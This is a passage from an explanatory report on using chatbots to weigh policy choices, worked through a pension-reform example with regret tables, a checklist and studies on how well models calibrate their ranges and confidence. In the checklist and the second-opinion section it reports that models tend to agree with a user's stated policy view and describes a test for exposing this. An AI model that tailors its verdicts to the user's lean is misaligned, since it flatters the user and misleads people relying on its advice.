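The next step is to look for a future in which the adjustable reform fails. Suppose the number of pensioners rises to 70, but parliament freezes the rate at 25% to avoid angering voters. The rate is then 10 points too low, and the adjustable reform costs 11% of wages, counting the harm to planning, while the fixed reform would have cost 5%. The adjustable reform's largest regret is now 6 points, so adding one future has reversed the ranking.

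The statistician L. J. Savage, who proposed choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, knew that the rule had such weaknesses. An unlikely disaster can dominate the decision, and participants can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give each future. Lempert and colleagues therefore look for small regret across many futures and report where the preferred strategy still fails. The ministry could revise the design to make a freeze less tempting, perhaps by capping the adjustable rate at 32% and paying the rest from general taxation, and then test the new version.

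### A sequence of checks

A user who wants to redesign a pension system with a chatbot's help could go through these steps:

| Step | In the pension example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts from values | Ask which claims events could prove wrong and which depend on who should pay | Reasonable, but untested |
| Ask for ranges and assumptions | Ask for the plausible range of contribution rates and the assumption that moves it most | Tested: ranges carry information but are often too narrow |
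| Ask about confidence separately | Ask how likely the forecast is to be right in a message of its own | Tested on questions with known answers, not on policy |
| Ask who loses | Ask which workers and pensioners would be worse off, and by how much | Reasonable, with indirect evidence |
| Repeat the question with the opposite lean | Ask as a supporter of a later pension age, then as an opponent, in separate conversations | Tested as a way to expose a model that follows the user |
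| Compare models | Put the question to several models separately | Evidence that it adds ideas, but it is a weak check on errors |
| Check sources | Read every study on which the recommendation depends | Well supported for finding false references |
| Pilot what can be reversed | Offer part-time retirement in some regions first | Well supported for direct effects, less so for a whole economy |

Separating facts from values takes one extra question. It matters because changing the goal can reverse the advice, as it did when Mi and colleagues switched from GDP to social welfare.

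The American rulemaking study indirectly supports asking models who loses, because the models in it seldom raised the safety concerns that dominated unions' comments. Nobody has tested whether simply asking "Who loses?" would make models raise such concerns.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Models can easily give ranges, but the truth is likely to fall outside them more often than the models state. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models to forecast 1,000 quantities reported in the news, such as the size of a silver shortage. The models could search earlier news articles, and each had to give a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of its ranges containing the answer, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, with 61.5%. Even the best rate is just below the 80% needed to justify the fixed reform in the pension table.

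The ranges were still somewhat informative, because models gave wider ones when their estimates were further off. They were least dependable for very large numbers. Most models' ranges contained the answer over 80% of the time for quantities between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time for quantities above 100,000. It may therefore help to ask for a contribution rate in per cent instead of total spending in billions, although the study did not test the same forecast in different units.

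Results vary widely with the type of question. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for statistics about health, personality and jobs. Ranges that were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 9% to 44% of the time, and telling models to reason for longer did not reliably help. Vivalt's models did far better when they forecast the results of economic trials. Their 80% ranges mostly came close to containing the true result 80% of the time.

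A ministry can correct a model's ranges if it has a record of similar questions with known answers. Hobor and colleagues used a method called conformal prediction, which works in two steps:

error score = |true value − estimate| ÷ width of the stated range

corrected range = estimate ± q × width of the stated range

Here q is roughly the score that 95% of past errors fall below. If a model forecasts a contribution rate of 30%, with a range from 29% to 31%, the width is 2 points. If q is 1.5, the corrected range extends 1.5 times that width, or 3 points, on each side of the forecast, from 27% to 33%. The correction brought most of the ranges close to their target. It works only if the new question resembles the old ones, so a ministry could use it for next year's pension spending but not for a formula that no country has tried.

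### Asking about confidence separately

A model that states its confidence while answering may be more overconfident than one asked for it separately. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, using science exam questions in groups of ten. In one version, the model answered all ten and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, which they call answer-free confidence estimation, it first estimated how many it could answer correctly, then answered them in response to a separate prompt.

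On expert-level questions, the separation cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 32.2 to 21.1 points in physics, from 30.6 to 16.1 in chemistry and from 21.4 to 10.0 in biology. It made little difference on high-school questions. The method also gives one estimate for ten questions, so a user would not know which of ten claims about a pension reform to doubt.

Newer models may judge their confidence better if the user asks for it after the answer. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. Confidence stated afterwards was usually better calibrated, though the gains were modest and were largest in mathematics. This need not contradict the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, because they compared asking for confidence in a separate prompt with asking in a combined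 one, while Kale used a separate prompt both times. A separate prompt may help whether it comes before or after the answer.

A model's confidence also means something different before and after it reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that confidence before reasoning is about whether the model is likely to solve the problem, while confidence afterwards is about whether its particular answer is correct. A minister could first ask the model how well anyone can forecast the effect of a later pension age on jobs, and then, once it has given an estimate, how likely that estimate is to be within two points.

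Hiding from a model that it wrote an answer can also make its confidence in that answer more reliable. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. When the models gave confidence as a percentage, they rated answers presented as their own 18 points higher on average. Calibration improved when the answers appeared in the user's message, but part of that improvement was almost guaranteed. The models rated all four options for each question, and three of the four were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence would tend to improve calibration.

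A minister could use this finding by pasting the model's forecast into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right. Writing "here is a forecast" is safer than writing "here is my forecast", because models tend to agree with a user's stated view on policy. None of these experiments used policy questions, so the best wording for a pension forecast is unknown.

### Second opinions from people and machines

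A user can repeat the question with the opposite lean, as Pradhan and colleagues did in their test. If the verdict changes with the lean, the user should disregard both verdicts but may keep the arguments. If it stays the same, it may still reflect the model's own bias. One pair of replies can mislead, so the test is worth repeating when a decision depends on it.

Asking a second model may bring in new ideas, but models agree with one another so often that their agreement adds little confidence. Having them debate does not clearly solve this. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. The groups used versions of GPT-5.6, sometimes alongside two open-weight models. Before each reply, Qian instructed the model to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

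The instruction strongly affected how the debate sounded. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, depending on the group, but in only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet they ended with the same answer they started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. A minister who reads a fierce debate about pensions might assume that the final recommendation has withstood a challenge, when the models were mostly following an instruction about tone. Qian did not measure the quality of the answers, and keeping an answer can be right. But several studies that Qian cites found that debate did not reliably beat one well-prompted model on tasks with known answers.

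Debate can also narrow the discussion. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three small models discuss the effects of 20 events on American inflation. Their arguments were most varied when they could not see one another's replies. The measure of variety counted shared words, so some of the drop may come from models repeating each other's phrases. Only one form of debate, in which a judge model silenced the lowest-ranked participant, brought forecasts significantly closer together than independent answers did, and agreement reached that way is poor evidence that the forecast is right.

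These studies support collecting each model's answer separately before showing any model the others' answers. A user could then ask each model what evidence would change its recommendation, and give the points of disagreement to a human expert. That last step is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it.

### What a pilot can settle

A pilot replaces some of the model's forecasts with measured results. The ministry could offer part-time retirement to randomly chosen eligible workers in each region and vary the share chosen between regions, as in the French job-counselling trial. It could then measure how many people work longer and whether they take hours from other workers.

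Some reforms can't be tested properly in a pilot. A worker who knows that a scheme will end in two years may ignore it or rush to use it, and neither response shows what a permanent rule would do. A government also can't give people back the years they spent saving for a pension that it later abolished. For such reforms, advice has to rely more on comparing how they would perform across many possible futures.

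### Longer answers, slower decisions and the status quo

Someone who asks three models the same question, worded to lean first one way and then the other, has six answers to read before checking any studies. Comparing reforms across many possible futures takes even more work. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists this burden as a drawback of robust decision making, alongside the advantage that the method needs no probabilities. According to *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025), climate policy analysts often study uncertainty but rarely use the results to design robust policies.

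Delay can also cost money. If the pension scheme needs a rate of 21% next year but the rate stays at 20% while the ministry compares forecasts, the scheme falls short by 1% of wages. Ministries can limit the work by first checking whatever would change the decision. To use the pension table, for example, officials need to know only whether the probability of the central forecast is above 80%.

Caution can also become an excuse for doing nothing, which *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes as a common response to uncertainty. Some decision rules make this worse. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, warns that choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad is often too conservative.

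Regret is a fairer test because it also counts the harm from inaction, if the ministry includes inaction among the options. Leaving the contribution rate at 20% would miss the required rate by 5, 10 or 15 points in the three futures. The largest regret for inaction is 14, far above that of either reform. The same rule can favour faster change in climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used it to compare policies across climate-economy models built in different ways, and found that seeking robustness led to faster emissions cuts.

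Adjustable reforms carry a related risk. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision makers sometimes feign flexibility to put off a hard choice or leave it to somebody else. For example, a law that promises to "review pensions in five years" doesn't commit anyone to changing them. The law could instead raise the contribution rate by half a point for each extra pensioner per 100 workers. This is just as flexible, but the increases happen automatically unless parliament votes to stop them.
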